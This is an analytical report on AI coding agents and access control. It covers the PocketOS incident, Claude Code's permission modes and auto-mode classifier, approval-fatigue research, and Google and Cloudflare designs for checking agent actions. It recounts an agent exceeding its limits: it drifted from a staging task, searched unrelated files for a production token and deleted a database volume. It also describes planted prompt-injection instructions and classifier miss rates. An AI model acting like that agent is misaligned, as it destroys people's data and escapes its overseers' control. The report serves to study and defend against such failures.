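A project token, the obvious choice for a narrow job, might not have prevented the deletion. A company usually manages domains for its live service, so PocketOS would probably have needed a token for production. That token would have permitted the same request unless Railway stops project tokens from deleting volumes, and its documentation doesn't mention such a restriction.

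Railway's ordinary tokens limit where the holder can act much more than what the holder can do there. Crane goes further and complains that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, which overlooks the narrower levels. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer had asked for a read-only token to give "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents. Customers also had practical reasons to choose the broadest level. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao describes a command that failed until the customer followed another forum member's advice and replaced a workspace token with an account token.

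Railway has since told AI agents to use the narrowest token that does the job. In that guidance, Railway also describes OAuth access at viewer, member or administrator level, with access tokens that expire after an hour.

Nobody had delegated this token to the agent. Crane had approved a task in staging, and the agent took the token from a file. Railway's server could check only that the token was valid, much as Salesforce's server could when a thief presented Drift's tokens. The argument that granting access already serves as the check therefore doesn't apply, because PocketOS never granted the agent access to production.

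### How Railway thinks agents differ from people

Abdelwahab explains the incident with three main claims about agents: their interpretation of a task can drift, they have "no real sense of blast radius" (how far an action's damage will spread), and they tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help.

The incident supports the claim about drift well. The agent went from working on a login problem in staging to trying to delete a volume, and it searched unrelated files for a token that would let it do so. An engineer could have had the same bad idea, but would have had more than one chance to notice that the job had changed.

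The evidence on consequences is mixed. The agent misjudged what its request would destroy, but the forum customer made a very similar mistake eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. Abdelwahab says a person knows production from staging "even when the API treats them the same". That knowledge is of limited use when the request identifies a volume only by a string of letters and digits.

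The agent carried on after it hit an obstacle, but neither account shows it carrying on after its mistake. The damage came from one request, and the agent explained what it had done when Crane questioned it. The nine seconds also mattered less than they seem to, because a person who pasted the same request into a terminal would have lost the data just as quickly.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly made that decision, but PocketOS did leave a powerful token where the agent could read it. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user comments that customers should be fine if they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this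 guy did". PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway.

The case against Cursor is harder to assess. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails "can stop" commands that would damage production, and they didn't stop this one. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict agents, after an agent ran commands despite being told to run nothing. But Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned on that mode or any approval prompts in April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

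The agent acted against its instructions, at least in spirit. The rule it quoted in its explanation forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command. But most people would see that the rule's purpose covered a database too. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right, because a company that relies on a model to interpret a rule sensibly has no protection when the model misinterprets it.

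Railway seems to bear the largest share of the responsibility. It already had a working safeguard, an employee had explained the gap in it to a customer who lost data as a result, and closing the gap took only days. PocketOS's mistake was serious but ordinary, since developers often keep tokens in files and Railway's screen made it easy to miss how much the token could do. Railway's documentation had warned that deletion through the interface was permanent. That warning is a fair defence against the charge that Railway concealed the risk, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk in place.

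### Narrower scope, a confirmation step or a delay

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion and even a short outage. But someone has to choose that scope in advance, and the host has to offer it. The token levels Railway describes don't clearly include one for domains alone.

A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete it. If Railway had asked for the volume's name, the agent could probably have looked it up and entered it. Railway's command-line tool has the same weakness. Its published code for managing volumes includes a confirmation prompt and a two-factor check, but an example in the help text deletes a volume with a "--yes" flag, which normally answers such a prompt in advance. Crane therefore wants confirmation by a separate route, such as a text message or an email.

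A text message would probably have saved PocketOS, because Crane wasn't expecting any deletion. The message would have been less reliable if it had described the volume as part of staging, as the agent guessed it was. Requiring one would also stall a script that deletes test databases at night.

A delay works even if nobody predicts what the token might do or answers a message at the right moment. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion. The application might still have gone down until someone restored the volume, but not for 30 hours. Like the refund rights for payments under a mandate, a delay lets people reverse a bad action but doesn't prevent it.

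The delay can inconvenience customers. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan couldn't reinstall an application because a deleted volume still counted toward a storage limit. The reply was that customers can't force the deletion themselves. But the same restriction stops an agent from skipping the wait.

A delay on one command also leaves other ways to destroy the data. In May 2026, a customer lost a production database by replacing its volume and asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The customer learned from the reply that the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. An agent that empties every table in a database would also leave the volume in place, so Railway would have no volume deletion to delay. Customers need a backup for that, preferably one the agent can't delete.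 Railway now offers a recovery feature that keeps its archive in separate storage.

Another approach is to have someone review a change before it takes effect, as Railway requires for its own dashboard agent. In May, danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the data should still be there. If that is right, the agent only proposed much the same deletion that Cursor's agent had carried out, and no damage was done.

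In this case, the delay looks like the best single remedy. It would have worked with the token PocketOS had, and would also have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand. It can't help with an action that causes immediate harm, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider, so a narrower scope matters more there.

### Counting similar incidents

Reports of similar accidents continued through 2026. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season from a production server.

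*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the most systematic count, and it comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified incidents relevant to businesses, 188 of which caused direct harm without an outside attacker. In 65 incidents, an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources.

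The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither of the totals, 344 and 188. The category for real-world damage includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which have little to do with delegated credentials. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, but Railway says it recovered everything.

The underlying records contain mistakes too. An article reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday that year.

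Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if agents were becoming less prone to error, and press interest would lead to more of them being reported. But companies have good reasons to keep accidents quiet, so the true number is probably much higher than any public count.

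Surveys don't depend on public reports, but they use looser definitions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), about two thirds of organisations reported an incident related to AI agents in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The security company Token Security commissioned that survey. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a similar share from a survey by the research firm EMA. Acting out of scope could mean deleting a database or merely opening the wrong file. To compare agents with people, someone would need to divide the number of harmful deletions by each group by the number of changes that group made, and none of these sources does that.

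## Asking a person to approve each action: Claude Code

Nobody approved the command that deleted PocketOS's database. An obvious remedy is to ask a person before each action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, launched with that check, asking before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved nearly every request, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making an automatic check the default instead. With that setting, most actions don't need a person's approval, but software inspects the riskier ones.

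### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

Claude Code combines a language model with an ordinary program on the developer's computer. The model proposes an action, and the program runs it, refuses it or asks the user. Users and their employers can write rules that allow certain commands, deny them or require the user's approval each time. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules, and instructions to the model can't change them. Unlike the written rule at PocketOS, these rules don't depend on the model obeying them.

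If no rule settles the matter, the result depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six:

| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent can read files in the project. Most edits, commands and network requests need approval. |
| Accept edits | The agent can also edit files and run common file commands inside the project folder. |
| Plan | The agent investigates and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. |
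| Auto | A second AI model reviews riskier actions in the user's place. |
| Don't ask | The agent can do only what Manual mode permits without a prompt or a rule allows. The program refuses everything else. |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs immediately. |

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent decides to release the fix to customers as well. Manual mode would require the developer to approve the release. Auto mode would block it unless the developer had clearly requested it, and bypass mode would allow it. A rule that denies the release command would stop it in every mode.

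A sandbox also reduces the number of approval prompts. The operating system prevents the agent's commands from changing files outside the project folder and, by default, from accessing the network. Because of these limits, most commands can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use.

### How often users approve

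Users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeated the figure in May and attributed it to telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to the company. The share had reached 97 percent by August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not state how many prompts or users either figure covers.

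People can read every request carefully and still approve almost all of them. If one proposed action in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99.9 percent. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented and 3 percent of the individual requests, which is more revealing than the high approval rate. Users do push back on some things, although many may have rejected a plan because they wanted a better one rather than because it was dangerous.

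Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

People with more experience of Claude Code more often let it act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions.

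Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). A person watching for trouble is also unlikely to stop a mistake that happens as fast as the one at PocketOS.

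### Why people miss dangerous requests

Security researchers studied this problem well before coding agents existed. They call it habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used brain imaging to show that responses to security warnings weaken as the warnings recur. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about two seconds after three exposures. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like a familiar one. They may therefore pay no more attention to a dangerous command in the usual approval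 box than to a routine one.

With AI agents, people call this approval fatigue. In the largest test of it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

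The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose data was at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even at the start the testers approved more than four fifths of the dangerous commands.

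Part of the problem may be that prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt might show a command that runs a script, for instance, but not what the script does to the user's files, so reading the prompt slowly wouldn't help much.

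Being careful doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67 percent, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained both their knowledge and their habits.

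People also admit to being inattentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, a third had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved by default. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

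### What the automatic check examines

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, setting aside any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo. It sends the remaining actions, including most shell commands and network requests, to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

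The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning toward blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons about the same material before deciding. That material includes the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It excludes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier, and the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider could plant instructions. A separate scanner checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

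The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorized the action, and it can block an unauthorized action even if it serves the user's goal. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). When the agent tries to delete the shared copies on a server, the classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. By default, it also blocks releases to customers, mass deletion of cloud storage, transfers of sensitive data outside the company, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

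Another of Anthropic's examples, published a month before the PocketOS deletion, closely resembles it. An agent that can't log in starts searching the computer for other tokens, and the classifier blocks the search because those tokens may be for a different job. PocketOS was using Cursor, so auto mode wasn't running.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also approve a blocked action, but has to name what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough to permit a command that overwrites shared history, because it doesn't identify the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

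In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they include none that everybody overlooked.

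Newer results are mostly better. In the August study, the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, though these were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also reports that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped find weaknesses. In another outside evaluation, no planted instruction succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even in bypass mode, so this result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

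Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### What to expect from 100,000 actions

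Suppose a team's agents send the classifier 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. With a miss rate of 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the results are roughly:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocked actions are harmful, or about one in six. False alarms outnumber real ones because harmless actions are so much more common, even though the classifier rarely makes a mistake about any one of them. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

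h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f].

With only ten harmful actions in 100,000, this share falls to about 2 percent.

The team should therefore not treat a block as proof that the agent has misbehaved, and a false alarm must cause little disruption. Letting the agent try another way keeps the work moving, whereas stopping the whole job or calling an engineer each time would constantly interrupt it.

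It should also ignore the overall accuracy, which is 99.6 percent. A check that allowed everything would score 99.9 percent and stop nothing.

For the same reason, the number of blocks is weak evidence of how useful the check is. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineer reports that about 10 percent of his team's sessions contained a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 25 reviewed actions has nearly a 10 percent chance of a block even if every action is harmless.

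Most importantly, the team has to plan for the 17 harmful actions that get through. Missing 17 is much better than missing 100, and it may be acceptable if the worst outcome is losing an afternoon's work. If one of the 17 could delete the customer database, either the agent shouldn't have a credential that allows it, or the deletion needs a delay like Railway's. Anthropic makes the same argument for sandboxes, saying that any check based on probabilities will sometimes miss, so something else must limit the damage.

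A stricter setting would catch more harmful actions but block far more harmless ones. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the harmful cases and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. In this example, it would stop about ten more harmful actions and block about 8,100 more harmless ones, or almost 800 false alarms for each additional harmful action stopped.

If people behaved like Anthropic's testers, asking them to approve every action would take more time and stop fewer harmful actions. At five seconds a prompt, 100,000 approvals would take 139 hours, and about 86 of the 100 harmful actions would still go ahead. This comparison is rough because the testers saw different commands from those used to calculate the 17 percent figure.

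### Whether approval fatigue justifies fewer checks

Approval fatigue is a good reason to exempt an agent from most approval prompts, but not from every check. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. For obvious dangers like these, it makes sense to have a classifier do the checking.

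Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company benefits from fewer restrictions on its product, but the independent surveys suggest the same. Bypass mode goes much further than this argument supports, because it removes the approval prompt and replaces it with almost nothing.

A popular compromise is to let software handle routine actions and ask people only about the important ones, in the hope that people who get fewer questions will answer them more carefully. Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some reason to doubt this. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such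 as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven unwanted ones. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, so fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more careful.

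A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" 81 percent of the time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Most of the others went ahead because participants approved them when asked. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and writing one may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions.

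Yan's participants still did far better than the testers, only 13.6 percent of whom refused a dangerous command. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve some of the most sensitive actions without scrutiny. Showing the consequences of each action in the prompt may matter more than reducing the number of prompts.

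### What a person knows about the purpose

Defenders of human approval can reply that a person knows what the work is for. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody wanted. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too. Auto mode might not have prevented this, since it generally lets the agent edit files in its working folder. The developer would have recognised the mistake immediately on seeing the wrong project's name.

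The classifier's errors support this reply. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history. The user knows whether they meant that, whereas the classifier has to infer it from a few words.

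Users can supply some of this knowledge in advance. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code and two competing products on actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Claude Code's check missed 67 percent of 24 such actions in one comparison and 42 percent in another. When the request stated what the user had authorized, the miss rate fell to 8 percent. It also fell sharply for the other two products. Giving those two products' checks a stronger model had not reduced misses, because they lacked information about what the user had authorized.

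However, nobody can write down every purpose beforehand, and people change their minds. In Yan's experiment, 88 percent of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although the call wasn't part of the task. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. If so, some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures were reasonable decisions to extend the task, which a machine check had no authority to make.

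This argument supports human approval where the purpose is uncertain and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the payroll agent, software could check the routine steps and request the manager's approval only before a salary goes to a new account. The approval request should give the employee's name, the old and new accounts, and the source of the request to change them. The manager may know that the employee is on leave and unlikely to have sent the email, which the classifier couldn't infer from her instructions to the agent.

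## Automatic checks on every action: the Google and Cloudflare designs

Claude Code's auto mode checks one agent on a developer's computer, while Google and Cloudflare each published a design in 2026 for automatically checking every action that agents take across a whole company. Neither design exempts an agent because of whose authority it holds. Google adds an AI system that evaluates the circumstances of a request, whereas Cloudflare tries to give the agent so few permissions that little evaluation is needed.

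### BeyondCorp and the person at the laptop

In 2014, many companies still trusted anyone connected to the office network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how Google was moving to base trust on the user and the device instead, so that an engineer in a coffee shop would face the same checks as one in the office.

When an engineer opens Google's code-review site, her laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as one the company manages. She logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a short-lived token. On every request, a proxy in front of the site then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. A laptop without recent security updates might have a lower trust level.

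An agent running under her account on that laptop could pass all these checks. The second factor showed that she was there when she logged in, but not that she is behind a request the agent makes an hour later. Checking more often wouldn't help, because BeyondCorp already checks every request, and what it checks is the user and the laptop, which stay the same whatever the agent does. The checks also apply mainly to whole applications, which may be enough for a person who opens a few dozen documents a day, but an agent could read thousands.

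While Google was moving employees to BeyondCorp, it allowed exemptions for work the new system didn't support yet. Employees had to choose from a list of known cases and get approval, and the exemption ended once the system supported the work. Exemptions didn't depend on how much Google trusted the employee.

### A decision for each action and document

In May 2026, Google published a successor, *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which proposes deciding separately whether to allow each action on each resource, such as a single document. The same system covers people and agents, whether a request comes through a website or a programming interface. Railway's deletion delay would have failed that last requirement because it covered only the company's website.

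Fixed rules set minimum requirements that always apply. On top of these, an AI system called a reasoning engine considers the requester's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, and how sensitive the data is. It can allow the request, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require the person to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can impose a "containment", which withdraws some or all of the person's access. Sometimes only the security team can lift it, perhaps after interviewing the person and their manager.

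The engine can't reason at length about every request without making people wait, so AI systems do much of the work beforehand by turning personnel records, project assignments and documents into labels such as "works for customers A, B and C" or "highly confidential". When a request arrives, a quick rule can compare the labels.

A slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions, such as somebody opening 500 percent more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski expect such investigations to take minutes instead of hours or days, but the thief in the Drift case copied Cloudflare's support records in just over three minutes. The quick rules would have to stop a theft like that, because the slower analysis could easily finish too late.

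### SalesGenie and the planning document

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the difference with SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that is allowed to read sales reports. It tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp lets the request through because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.

Under Beyond Zero, the engine also checks the person's job and recent behavior. He works only on financial-services accounts in the northeast, and his risk score is higher because he recently tried to open other things unrelated to his work. The document has the highest confidentiality rating, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it. Company policy requires anyone opening such a document to have a work assignment that calls for it. He has none, so the system issues two challenges.

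First he must confirm that he meant the agent to open the document. This would catch an agent that had departed from its task or followed a planted instruction. Then he must get approval from the team that owns the data, in case he is the one misbehaving. If he fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs that he has been trying to take data out of the company, the system contains him.

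A fixed rule stops SalesGenie, so the AI matters most in preparing the labels. An ordinary list of permitted readers, if kept up to date, would also have stopped the request. Google's approach avoids maintaining a list for every document, but it depends on the AI correctly classifying both the document and the person's work. If the AI had rated the planning document as routine, SalesGenie would probably have read it.

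### Fewer challenges for low-risk actors

Valente and Zalewski also suggest that the engine could eventually relax some controls. It might stop requiring a person to touch a security key if they keep showing up at the same hour in the same place, then require it again if their behaviour changes.

This is more the result of a check than an exemption from one. The engine still evaluates the request and drops one proof of identity because other evidence supports the same conclusion. European banks do something similar when they waive strong customer authentication for payments that their fraud monitoring rates as low-risk. The payroll agent would be exempt if the system stopped evaluating its requests because it had the manager's authority.

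But the suggestion makes the engine's mistakes more serious. If the engine can waive challenges, a mistake can let in somebody the usual check would have stopped. That can't happen if the engine can only add challenges to the fixed rules.

The evidence in this example is also more informative about people than about agents. An agent that runs at 2 a.m. every day on the same server looks regular even on the night it reads an invoice containing planted instructions. A decision to challenge an agent less often should therefore depend on what it has read and what it is about to do, rather than on its habits.

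### Cloudflare's task-length credentials

Cloudflare published its design, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, in August 2026. It proposes reducing what the agent can do, which leaves "less to judge in the first place". Here an agent means a single run of a single task, so tomorrow's run of the same job counts as a new agent and has to get its permissions again.

Somebody first writes a template for the task, listing what it may read and where it may send results. When a run starts, the system combines the template with the limits on everyone involved. If T is the set of actions in the template, P what the person or system that started the task may do, S what the agent service may do, and R what the owners of the data allow, the run's ceiling is

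C = T ∩ P ∩ S ∩ R.

This extends the earlier rule for Kiro, which combined what the user may do with what the company lets agents do. Here the company also sets limits for each task, and the agent can't negotiate higher limits while it works.

The agent's token expires by the time the task ends, often within minutes. It is also bound to a cryptographic key held by the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. The model never receives the key, and each request must include a fresh proof that the sender has it. A thief who copied only the token, as in the Drift case, couldn't use it.

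An intruder who takes over the harness may still be able to use the key. The proof also covers only the address and type of the request, not its contents. For the payroll agent, it would cover the instruction to update a record at a certain address, but not the new bank account number. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to freeze the whole request before the check and then send exactly that version.

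The service that runs the agents still has an identity with broad permissions, which it uses to get a narrow credential at the start of each task. The company has to protect that service particularly well, but it can at least keep the broad identity away from the model.

The harness and the network, both outside the model, enforce the task's policy. The harness refuses any tool call the policy doesn't name. The network separately blocks connections to destinations the policy doesn't allow, so a bug in the harness wouldn't by itself let the agent send data to them.

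The most unusual part is what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. When an agent reads protected data, the system follows preset rules to remove some of the agent's permissions for the rest of the task. Neither the agent nor a person can restore them during that task. Anyone who needs the wider permissions has to authorize a new task, which normally starts with the same restrictions if it includes the protected data.

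### The nightly reconciliation

Silverlock's main example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. In exceptional cases it may also contact a vendor's support desk.

1. When the run starts, the agent receives a ten-minute credential for the processor's report, the two ledgers, the support desk and the finance channel. It has no general ability to send messages or open web addresses.
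2. The agent requests the processor's report. Company policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model. The system closes the routes to the processor and the support desk, and every enforcement point confirms the change. Only then does the harness release the report.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains planted text telling it to attach the full account history to a support case, supposedly for an audit.
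4. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. If it tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network refuses too. Cloudflare's activity log records both refusals.
5. The agent finishes the comparison. A trusted program checks the result, stores it and gives the agent an identifier. The agent can post only the result with that identifier, and only to the finance channel. The result contains a status and some totals, with no space for free text.

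The planted instruction fooled the model, but the account history stayed inside the company. None of the checks had to recognise the text as an attack, because the agent already couldn't contact the support desk when it read the instruction.

That protection also blocks some legitimate messages. The agent can contact the support desk only before it reads the report, so it can ask about a report that hasn't arrived, but it can't ask about a discrepancy with the ledgers that it finds by reading the report. Reporting a genuine discrepancy to the vendor would take a new task, and somebody would have to authorize releasing any protected details.

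The design is also much better at preventing leaks than wrong answers. Planted text in the ledger could instead lead the agent to report that the accounts match when they don't. That report would fit the required format and reach the finance team. Silverlock doesn't promise that every permitted output is safe, and adds that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

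An agent that works for several people at once is a harder case. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks about the discussion. The agent would leak the figures if it used what it learned for Alice, but it would be much less useful if it used only what both of them may see. Silverlock isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today. The argument that an agent needs no checks because it stands in for its principal is especially weak here, since the agent has two principals with different permissions.

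### Judging before the task or during it

Cloudflare wants people to make most of the judgements when they write the template, before the task starts. They can inspect, test and argue about the template, but they have to foresee what the task will need, so the design suits predictable work such as a nightly reconciliation. Google's engine can respond to a request that nobody foresaw, which makes it better for an assistant that gets a different request every ten minutes. Silverlock thinks the two designs fit together, because a low ceiling on the agent's permissions leaves the engine less to assess.

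Google's approach has met more resistance. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who wrote that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea". An AI system might allow a request on Monday and refuse the same one on Tuesday, which would make its behaviour hard to test or audit. In Google's design the fixed rules still apply, so unpredictability mainly affects the extra protection the engine adds. The objection would be decisive if the engine replaced those rules, and it is more serious if the engine can also waive challenges.

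An attacker has more ways to influence Google's engine, because it can infer an agent's intent from logs of the agent's prompts, plans and tool calls, and planted text can affect all three. Silverlock warns about this, and accepts inferred intent as one signal of risk but not as the basis for enforcement. The engine is harder to manipulate when it relies on a person's job or a document's rating, as in the SalesGenie example, because text in an invoice can't easily change either.

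In Cloudflare's design, planted text can't raise the limit on the agent's permissions or reopen a closed route, as long as the agent can't bypass the checks. An attacker can still steer what the agent does within its permissions, and might also try to influence future ones. Cloudflare's system uses records of past runs to suggest changes to a template, so an attacker could make an agent keep attempting a forbidden action until it looked like a normal need. Silverlock therefore doesn't treat repeated refusals as enough evidence for a change, and has a person review each suggestion. Approved changes apply only to later tasks.

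### When the checking system breaks down

If part of Cloudflare's system fails to confirm a change in permissions, the harness withholds the protected data. Security engineers call this failing closed. Valente and Zalewski don't explain what Beyond Zero does if its reasoning engine stops working. It might keep applying the fixed rules alone, or it might refuse everything that normally needs the engine.

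Failing closed can disrupt service, as both companies found on 12 June 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its Access product, which controls who can reach a company's applications, couldn't retrieve its policies that day and refused every login that depended on a user's identity. Some administrator sessions that were already open didn't save their command logs.

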